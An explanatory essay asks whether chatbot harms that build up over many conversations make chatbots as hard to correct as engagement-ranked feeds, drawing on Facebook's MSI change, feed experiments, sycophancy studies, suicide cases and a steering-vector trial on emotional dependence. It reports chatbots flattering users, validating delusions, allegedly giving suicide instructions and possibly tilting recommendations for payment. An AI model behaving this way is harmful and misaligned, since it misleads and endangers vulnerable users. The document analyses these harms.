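# Chatbot harms that build up across many conversations, and whether they make chatbots as hard to correct as recommender feeds

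## How recommender feeds went wrong and why chatbots were expected to be easier to correct

A recommender feed is a stream of posts, videos or products that software selects and orders for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Examples include Facebook's News Feed, the "For you" tab on X (formerly Twitter) and the suggestions on Amazon's home page. A chatbot such as ChatGPT instead writes a new reply to whatever the user has typed.

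Critics have long blamed recommender feeds for spreading anger, falsehood and political hostility, and platforms have been slow to fix them. Common sense suggests that chatbots should be easier to correct, because their faults appear in plain words and anyone can read a bad answer and complain about it. But some of the harms that people now attribute to chatbots could build up over many conversations in which every reply looks acceptable. These include emotional dependence on a chatbot's company, false beliefs that strengthen over weeks of talk, a slight political or commercial tilt, and the loss of a skill. Whether such harms make chatbots as hard to correct as feeds depends partly on what went wrong with feeds and on who was in a position to notice.

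### How a feed ranks posts

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lays out the mechanism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A platform holds far more posts than it could score for every user on the spot, so software first narrows them to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a statistical model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. The estimate rests mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

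score = (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a like × probability of a like) + …

Some adjustments follow, for instance to stop one talkative friend from filling the screen.

The actions in that formula are forms of engagement, meaning user behavior that a company can count, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. A company presumably cares more about its revenue and whether people will still use the product next year. But neither helps software choose which of two posts to show first at a given moment, whereas the software can record whether a user clicks on each post it shows.

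A toy example with invented weights shows how much a feed's ranking depends on them. A comment counts for 15 points and a like for 1. A certain user has a 2% chance of commenting on Post A, a complaint about a new cycle lane, and a 10% chance of liking it. The same user has a 0.5% chance of commenting on Post B, a photograph of a sunset, and a 25% chance of liking it.

- Post A: 15 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.40
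- Post B: 15 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.325

The feed ranks the complaint above the sunset, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like the sunset and has only a 2% chance of commenting on the complaint. If the engineers cut the weight of a comment below 10, the sunset would rank first.

Real weights look much like this. In January 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment between 15 and 30, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports, from weights X has published, that X's weight for a reply is ten times its weight for a like. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all, so one reply isn't equal to ten likes. The formula can also subtract points. The code X released in January 2026 includes predictions that the user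 will block, mute or report an author, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes how these lower a post's score.

Suppose that people comment most when something annoys them. Annoying posts will then rise in every feed where the prediction holds, even though the toy formula has no term for annoyance. It would be hard to find a fault in any single post. The complaint about the cycle lane is fair, a real neighbour wrote it, and it breaks no rule. The problem, if there is one, is that the user saw seven such posts among the first fifty when a different weighting would have produced five. The user can't notice this difference without seeing the other feed.

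A single placement also proves little because the individual predictions are poor. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He thinks the algorithms are powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in aggregate.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook is the best-documented case, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large body of its internal papers. In January 2018 the head of News Feed announced that ranking would favour posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice. He said that research had suggested passive viewing was bad for people, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

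The company had a second motive that it publicized less. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and Metz reported for CNN Business that Facebook hurriedly settled on the new metric that December. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describe how the company measured success by a point total it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were.

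By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. In tests from August 2018, the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, people found content from close friends more trustworthy and more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users told the company that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the material now spreading was his most divisive. One BuzzFeed list that mocked white people drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from readers attacking the publisher or arguing with one another about race, while pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti was not a neutral source, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

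Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. According to their internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%, explicitly because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

A voter who came across one of the Polish party's attacks on a rival saw only ordinary politics. The party's staff could see the move from 50% to 80% because they had all the posts from before and after.

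How much of this Facebook caused is less certain than the headlines suggested. The evidence consists of memos, surveys and testimony from political parties, which have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats over fifteen months on Spanish public pages about politics, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry under any ranking. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

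The more damaging part of the story seems to be what happened inside the company once its staff suspected the problem.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts reshared far beyond the author's friends and followers. The team then focused on a part of the score that boosted a post if people further down the chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change beyond those subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the metric the company had adopted as a stand-in for its users' good. Facebook did not announce broader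 tests along similar lines until August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original change.

### What experiments on ranking have found

Platforms learn what a ranking change does mainly from A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. These tests detect small shifts in comments or time spent, but they are much worse at detecting a change like the one in Poland. If parties write angrier posts because such posts now spread further, users in the comparison group read them too, and the difference between the groups shrinks or disappears. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, raise this problem for controlled studies of recommenders in general, and add that outside researchers have restricted access to the results of platforms'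 internal tests.

Outside researchers have therefore had to build their own comparisons. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which gave them a second feed to compare, something an ordinary user lacks. Participants then rated the tweets, shuffled together, for the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and hostility towards political opponents, and said whether they wanted to see such tweets.

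Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to opponents, by 0.24, and lowered readers' opinion of the other side by 0.17. Users rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so people were responding to political material that they said, when asked, they didn't want.

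One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with about twenty tweets per person. Anger fell, but much of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the simulated feed held fewer tweets from opponents. Such a feed might be calmer but more insular. It would also be hard to build, because users seldom tell a platform what they value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a one-day discussion among 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms. The group saw a lot of unused potential in non-engagement signals, but named the quantity and quality of the data as barriers.

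None of this establishes that feeds change people for long. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The content changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but their affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to their own) did not detectably change. One companion experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources and another removed reshares. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports no reduction in polarised attitudes in either.

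A later experiment on X complicates that result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Switching the ranking off for people who already had it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches ranking off, as Meta's did, could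 miss an effect that had already happened.

Only about a quarter of the sample started on the chronological feed, and these people had turned down the default, so they may respond differently from other users. Affective polarization did not change on X, which agrees with the Meta result.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested instead whether a better ranking could do some good. Their browser extension used five alternative rankings to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking lifted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible outlets. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the two parties. That is small, though they point out that the gap in warmth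 between the parties has widened by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so this test showed only a slight conflict between the supposedly competing goals of a healthier feed and a profitable one.

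Ranking by engagement changes what people see, and on Twitter in 2023 it showed them more angry posts. The evidence that it shifts individual attitudes is mixed, and the effects are small. Whether feeds have coarsened politics as a whole is still unknown, because testing this would require changing everyone's feeds, including those of the people who write the posts. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their extension did, because people would change what they post in response. This is plausible but untested. Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 studies of recommenders and found that the results often disagree.

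### What the builders understood

An engineer who used to build music recommendation at a large technology company has disputed the common description of feed algorithms as black boxes, saying that the people who worked on them understood how they functioned. The engineer said the system used fairly old techniques. Engineers crafted the inputs by hand, a small neural network predicted several kinds of engagement, and a formula written by data scientists combined the predictions. The team A/B tested every adjustment on a huge scale and counted a 0.5% gain in a secondary metric as a major win. According to the engineer, only the social side effects of maximising engagement were hard to predict.

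This is one person's recollection, and music is a relatively mild case. Gizmodo, which published some of Facebook's internal papers on ranking, had the opposite impression and described a system that "very few people seem to understand". The two accounts conflict less than they appear to if one separates the formula from its effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calls social media algorithms simple to understand but thinks engineers have very little control over their effects, because they arise from users, authors and software responding to one another. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown too complex for the company to foresee how the 2018 change might backfire.

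Publishing the code doesn't remove the difficulty. Twitter had released its ranking code a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their study, but they still needed thousands of participants and seven weeks to find out how the feed affected people's opinions.

### The legibility argument

With chatbots, the situation looks reversed. A large language model computes its replies from billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand, and nobody can tell what most of them do by looking at them. The engineer from the music service remarked that recommenders are practically transparent by that standard. But a chatbot's output is a few paragraphs of ordinary language, and an observer can read both the reply and the message it answers. That suggests an argument for optimism, called the legibility argument here. The following version is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any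 particular author.

1. Anyone who has the conversation can read a bad reply in full.
2. Readers will recognise the reply as bad.
3. Enough of them will report it, to the developer or in public.
4. The developer can trace the behaviour and change it.

Therefore developers can correct chatbots more easily than platforms could correct feeds.

Much of this is right. The company that runs a chatbot also produces its words, while Facebook ranked posts written by other people and could always point that out. A developer can ask the model the same question a hundred times, adjust the training or the instructions, and ask again. Facebook had no way to test how Polish politics would have gone under the old ranking weights. Public complaints have also worked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of users posting examples of its flattery.

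The argument does not even need most users to be vigilant. The number of reports a developer receives is roughly

reports = replies × share that are bad × share of those that readers recognise × share of those that they report.

A hypothetical service sends ten million replies a day, and one in ten thousand contains the same glaring fault, which makes a thousand bad replies. If half of the users who get one notice, and one in a hundred of those complains, the developer receives five complaints a day about that fault. A developer that reads its complaints will find it within a week. The large number of users, which made the effects of feeds so hard to trace, helps reveal this kind of fault.

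One objection is that being able to correct a fault doesn't give a company a reason to do so. Facebook's staff had found and tested a remedy, but the company held back from using it widely. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* makes a similar case, predicting that AI will share five attributes through which social media did harm: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. On this view, a company's incentive to correct faults depends on how it earns its money, however readable its product is. A defender of the legibility argument can answer that embarrassment is also an incentive, and that a damning reply embarrasses its maker in a way that a slightly angrier feed never did. This seems a good answer for faults that embarrass the company.

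The legibility argument fails where readers do not recognise any of the bad replies. The number of reports is a product of several factors, including the share of bad replies that readers recognise, so if that share is zero, the formula gives zero reports, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. The argument therefore works best for what one might call screenshot-able harms, failures that a stranger can recognise from one reply or one short exchange. It works much less well for statistical harms, which show only when someone compares many replies, conversations or users.

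In the advertising example from the Schneier on Security essay, a user asks a chatbot for a good toaster and gets a sensible answer that names a brand. The chatbot may have named it because the toaster is good, or because the manufacturer paid the developer. The answer could be identical in both cases, so the user couldn't tell from the conversation which reason applied. To find out, somebody would need thousands of answers about toasters and a list of the companies that pay.

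## How acceptable replies can add up to harm

Suppose someone quarrels with a friend and asks a chatbot whether this proves that people can't be trusted. The reply acknowledges the hurt, offers a plausible interpretation of the quarrel and breaks no rule. After the next quarrel, the person asks again and gets a similar reply. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate how a reviewer could approve every reply and still miss a pattern that makes it harder for the person to consider other views. The paper does not claim that every chatbot behaves this way.

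Acceptable replies can add up to harm in at least three ways. Small shifts can accumulate in one person. A slight bias in the replies can reach so many people that the total effect matters, even though nobody is much affected. And a chatbot can leave most users unharmed while badly hurting a few, whose harm doesn't show up in the average. People often confuse all three with the simpler problem of plainly bad conversations that nobody who would object ever reads, because they are private.

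### Small shifts that accumulate in one person

A belief held at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is about −4.6. Log-odds make the arithmetic easier because, for someone who follows Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising beliefs), each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies this kind of model to a chatbot that keeps confirming what the user already thinks.

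A user might start out thinking there is a 1% chance that a neighbour is spying on them. If each exchange (one message and one reply) adds 0.05 to the log-odds of that belief, its probability rises to 1.05% after one exchange. No questionnaire would detect that change, and a stranger reading the reply would probably see nothing wrong with it. After 100 exchanges, the log-odds have risen by 5 to about +0.4, which is a probability of about 60%.

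This assumes that every shift is permanent. Suppose instead that only 95% of the accumulated shift survives each step:

new total = 0.95 × old total + 0.05

The total stops growing at 1.0, where the 5% lost at each step equals the 0.05 gained. The belief then levels off at about 2.7%, however many more exchanges follow.

| Share of the accumulated shift that survives each exchange | Belief after 100 exchanges | Belief in the long run |
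|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | approaches 100% |
| 99% | 19% | 60% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The chatbot's replies are equally persuasive in all three rows. The number of messages a person has exchanged with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how much the effects have built up, unless we also know how long they last.

Few experiments measure whether a chatbot's effect on people's opinions lasts. Nearly all have asked for opinions immediately after the AI interaction, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports an unusually long follow-up. Chatbots argued for policy positions with people in Britain, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. The effect had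 shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a smaller loss over one month, with between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remaining.

Two shorter studies found no fading, but neither is strong evidence. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue meant to make people readier to admit they might be wrong had the same estimated effect after 14 days as on the day itself, but given the margin of error, the effect could have shrunk by nearly half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still present after two weeks, but the study had a sample of about fifty people and excluded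 two outliers.

If 40% of a shift survives a month, fading at a steady rate, and each new conversation adds as much as the one before, then by a rough calculation the total effect would level off at about five times that of a single conversation for someone who has one a week, and about 33 times for someone who has one every day. The daily figure is surely too high, because few new arguments are left by the fortieth conversation on a subject. These chatbots also had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. Still, the known rates of fading don't rule out accumulation in heavy users. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

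Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing repetition directly in a three-week trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot (one that tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. If small shifts were piling up, the measures taken after each session should have risen, but only people's sense that the chatbot understood them did. Their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly.

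The sycophantic group did become more inclined than the neutral group to seek advice from the AI relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. But this difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top one. The trial may understate what happens in ordinary use, because the software wiped the chat history after every session and participants chose among 16 topics, so few can have spent all three weeks on one belief.

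Agreement with a chatbot can also grow for good reasons. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over a month. They judged misinformation better with the AI's help, so some of that increase was presumably justified.

### A slight tilt spread over many people

In the toaster example, suppose two rival manufacturers make equally good models. An even-handed chatbot would recommend each half the time, while a tilted one recommends the first in 52% of its answers. Over 100 million answers, the tilt changes the recommendation for two million shoppers. None of them is worse off, because the toasters are equally good. The harm falls on the second manufacturer, which takes no part in the conversations and so never sees an answer it could complain about.

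Detecting such a tilt takes a lot of answers. In a sample of n independent replies, chance alone moves the observed share by about 50/√n percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real tilt (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there (a two-sided test at the 5% level). To get both, the tilt must be about 2.8 times as large as the chance variation. For a tilt of 2 points:

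n ≈ (2.8 × 50 ÷ 2)² = 70² = 4,900

A shopper who asked about toasters once a day would need more than 13 years to collect that many answers. If one in a thousand of the hypothetical service's ten million daily replies recommended a toaster, the service would produce that many in about twelve hours. Comparing two chatbots, when neither is known to be even-handed, takes about 9,800 replies from each.

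The 4,900 questions have to be independent, because if a tester sends the same one every time, a quirk in how the model handles that wording could pass for a general preference. Somebody also has to classify each reply, which is easy with toaster brands and much harder with politics. Within those limits, an outsider who already suspects a tilt and knows which answers to count can find it fairly easily, even though users can't see it, since 4,900 questions are cheap to send.

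Whether a small effect on many people amounts to a serious harm depends on the kind of effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects as small as those in their trial can have meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. This is convincing when the total has consequences of its own, as with sales or votes in a close election. It is less clear for feelings. Whether a barely noticeable loss of satisfaction in 100 million people is as bad as deep misery in a thousand is an ethical question that no sample size will settle.

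### Serious harm to a few people

If a chatbot lowered the well-being of one user in a thousand by 20 points on a 100-point scale and raised everyone else's by a tenth of a point, average well-being would rise by 0.08 points. A company with 100 million users that tracked only the average would conclude that its product was mildly good for people, even though it had been disastrous for 100,000 of them.

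Research on feeds offers a milder real example. Li and colleagues cite work on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a chapter from a longer report on AI and human autonomy, draws a strong conclusion from such findings. It argues that when researchers combine all users, uses and kinds of content in one measure, such as screen time, a small average effect is mathematically inevitable, whether or not some people suffer serious harm.

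That criticism of the averages is fair, but it isn't evidence of hidden harm, because the average would also be small if nobody had been seriously hurt. Li and colleagues point out that searching through subgroups has its own danger. A researcher who checks twenty groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look affected by chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose some of their subgroups in advance, which reduces this danger. They found that the effects of the sycophantic chatbot were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. This suggests that the modest effects they measured occur in ordinary users. We can't learn much about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe from their trial of 1,364 people, because it would contain only one or two cases.

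### Plainly bad conversations that stay private

The best-known chatbot tragedies don't fit any of these descriptions well. Morrin and colleagues (2026) recount several in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. In the end, the chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. In another case, ChatGPT told a 25-year-old man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder that he should be angry and that he wasn't wrong to want blood. He died the same month in a confrontation he had sought with the police.

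A screenshot is enough to show what is wrong with those messages, without 4,900 replies or a theory of accumulation, but no outsider saw them in time. The legibility argument fails here because the only reader was the user, who may have been the person least able to recognise the danger and had no reason to report a companion he trusted. As Li and colleagues note, a conversation tailored to one person may be visible mainly to that person and the provider, while many people can inspect a public post.

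The distinction matters for the remedy, because a plainly bad conversation only has to reach a person or software that can recognise it. Once such a transcript becomes public through a lawsuit or a newspaper, the legibility argument largely holds, but too late for the user. Even publication may not be enough. A 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 had shared some of his conversations online, including passages in which ChatGPT seemed to validate his belief that she had poisoned him.

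These cases are therefore weak evidence that acceptable replies do serious harm. The thousands of earlier messages may well have mattered, but the chatbots also sent replies that nobody would defend.

### Whether reading the whole conversation is enough

Morrin and colleagues nevertheless argue that the earlier messages are the important part, because risk often builds over the course of a dialogue without a single tipping point. Clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or suicidal crises. Other users lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people, and this can happen when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) likewise locates the danger in the dependence that gradually develops when a chatbot comforts someone over a long period.

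Most safety tests grade a single reply, or the last reply in a short scripted dialogue, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues compare such testing to an alcohol programme that looks only for people who already have jaundice. They want evaluators to assess whole dialogues, score them turn by turn, and check short tests against realistically long ones.

A defender of the legibility argument can accept nearly all of this. If the fault lies in the conversation, someone should read the conversation, which is still ordinary text, unlike a feed's ranking.

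There is good evidence for this reply. The test set *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the opening turn was clean and the first violation came later. A reviewer would have to read past the opening to find the fault, but could then find it in a particular reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes scoring both single exchanges and whole conversations, and the average of the exchange scores closely tracked the conversation scores. Developers can run such tests too. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn evaluation from OpenAI in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave worse answers about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

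A single grade for a conversation can also hide poor replies that grading each one would reveal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a simulated 17-year-old who discloses self-harm to GPT-4o. The model averaged 6.76 for detecting the crisis over the whole conversation, but scored as low as 3.6 in the early turns, when the disclosure came. Higher scores near the end raised the average.

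Reading transcripts has limits too, because the meaning of a reply depends on what came before it. In a standard test, a user mentions losing a job and then asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A chatbot that just lists bridges answers the question but misses a possible sign of suicide risk. If the user mentions the job in one conversation and asks about bridges in another, both transcripts could look harmless. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* for following users across sessions, because a trend in someone's remarks can reveal a risk that one session doesn't. How much the spacing matters is still unclear. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that no study it reviewed had isolated the effect of spreading the same warning signs through an otherwise identical conversation.

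A user's history is also text, so in principle someone could read it. Recommender feeds show why that history is useful. According to CFG, the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, established that algorithms had served her more than 2,100 items related to depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months. No single post could show that she was receiving more than eleven a day. Someone who sees only one screenshot doesn't have this kind of record, and complaint systems that require users to identify the item at fault don't collect it. Li and colleagues recommend letting users report a sequence of replies without having to pick out one offending sentence.

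Even experts can disagree about how to rate a single reply. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from four models. They agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others prioritized engagement or cultural context. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, tried to measure drift by having raters judge replies in isolation. It withdrew the measure after agreement between raters came out at 0.03 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

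Morrin and colleagues' other claim, that transcripts alone are insufficient however long they are, is harder to answer. They argue that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Some of a psychiatrist's highest-risk patients say the least, and some whose speech is very disordered are no danger to anyone. Evaluators should therefore also ask users how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strong their urge to continue is, and then find out how they slept and what they did. Morrin and colleagues also want clinicians to collect transcripts with patients' consent and link them to health records.

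Developers can still catch some of these harms by reading whole conversations. If a model endorses a delusion at turn 80, a developer can correct it without knowing how the user slept. But when every reply is defensible, the developer also needs to know what happened to the user. One expert in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gave the example of telling someone that they are doing fine, which might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. For another user the same words would be true and kind. The two transcripts could be identical, so a developer could distinguish the cases only by learning what happened to each person afterwards.

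## Emotional dependence

Much of the research that follows chatbot users for weeks or months concerns emotional dependence. A dependent person keeps wanting a chatbot's company, and feels distress at losing it, so strongly that it may displace friends, sleep or other good things. The worry is that people may want a chatbot more over time even as it benefits them less. Missing a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, any more than missing a colleague is.

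### How wanting can outlast liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but with repeated exposure, wanting sometimes continues after liking fades. A gambler, for example, may feel driven to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. In milder cases, the activity only takes up time that the person would have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing other people.

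In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots that behave like friends. If they do, they should find such a chatbot less engaging as the novelty wears off, yet grow sadder at having to stop using it.

The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), needed chatbots that differed in friendliness and in as little else as possible. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify, and trained a steering vector for it. This is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity while it composes a reply:

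steered activity = normal activity + λ × vector

The vector came from thousands of pairs of replies, with one "relationship-seeking" reply in each pair and one that was not. A relationship-seeking reply might contain jokes, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through something similar, or signs of investment in the user. The trial set the vector's strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, unchanged at 0, and as warm as the trial allowed at 1.

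The researchers used a steering vector because users can talk a model out of a written instruction to be friendly. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about 4. The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warm models therefore probably flattered people more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

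The main trial ran in spring 2025 and enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these models for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined how warm the model was, whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

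The participants were ordinary people. A third of those in the main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### What four weeks with a warmer chatbot did

After every conversation, participants rated on a 100-point scale how engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, they rated the warm models (λ above 0) 11 points higher on average than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

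Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from first session to last, the warm models lost about 3.2 points and the cold models gained about 3.6. Slightly more than half of the change in the gap between them therefore came from people growing to like the cold models, rather than getting bored with the warm ones. People never found the warm models more helpful; the difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

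Wanting, by contrast, increased. At the end of each week, participants rated their agreement with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose in all groups by about 1.9 points a week, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ. People who had talked to the warm models also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

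Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may have been regret about the end of a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. But this can't explain the difference between warm and cold models, because everyone had the same pay and end date.

In many good marriages, excitement also declines as attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues answer that mutual understanding deepens in a healthy relationship, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week, especially with warmer models. This is a fair reply, but it leaves out that people still felt better understood by the warm models over the month as a whole, by about 10 points, although that advantage was shrinking.

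Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at extreme warmth (λ = 1). The researchers also had another model grade replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. They put the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28, and the trend was upwards. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment, though this comparison depends on one automated grader and a hundred test prompts.

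Warm models did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). This is good evidence against either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm for the average person over four weeks. People did feel slightly more cheerful straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect also shrank over the weeks.

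The subject of conversation mattered a little more. After a month of conversations, people who had talked about their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than people who had argued about policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed the feature. When asked whether the AI remembered their previous conversations, those who had it gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those who didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their health, and it only slightly increased how much they saw it as a friend. This may be because a warm manner already makes people feel known. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm model thought it was more tailored to them.

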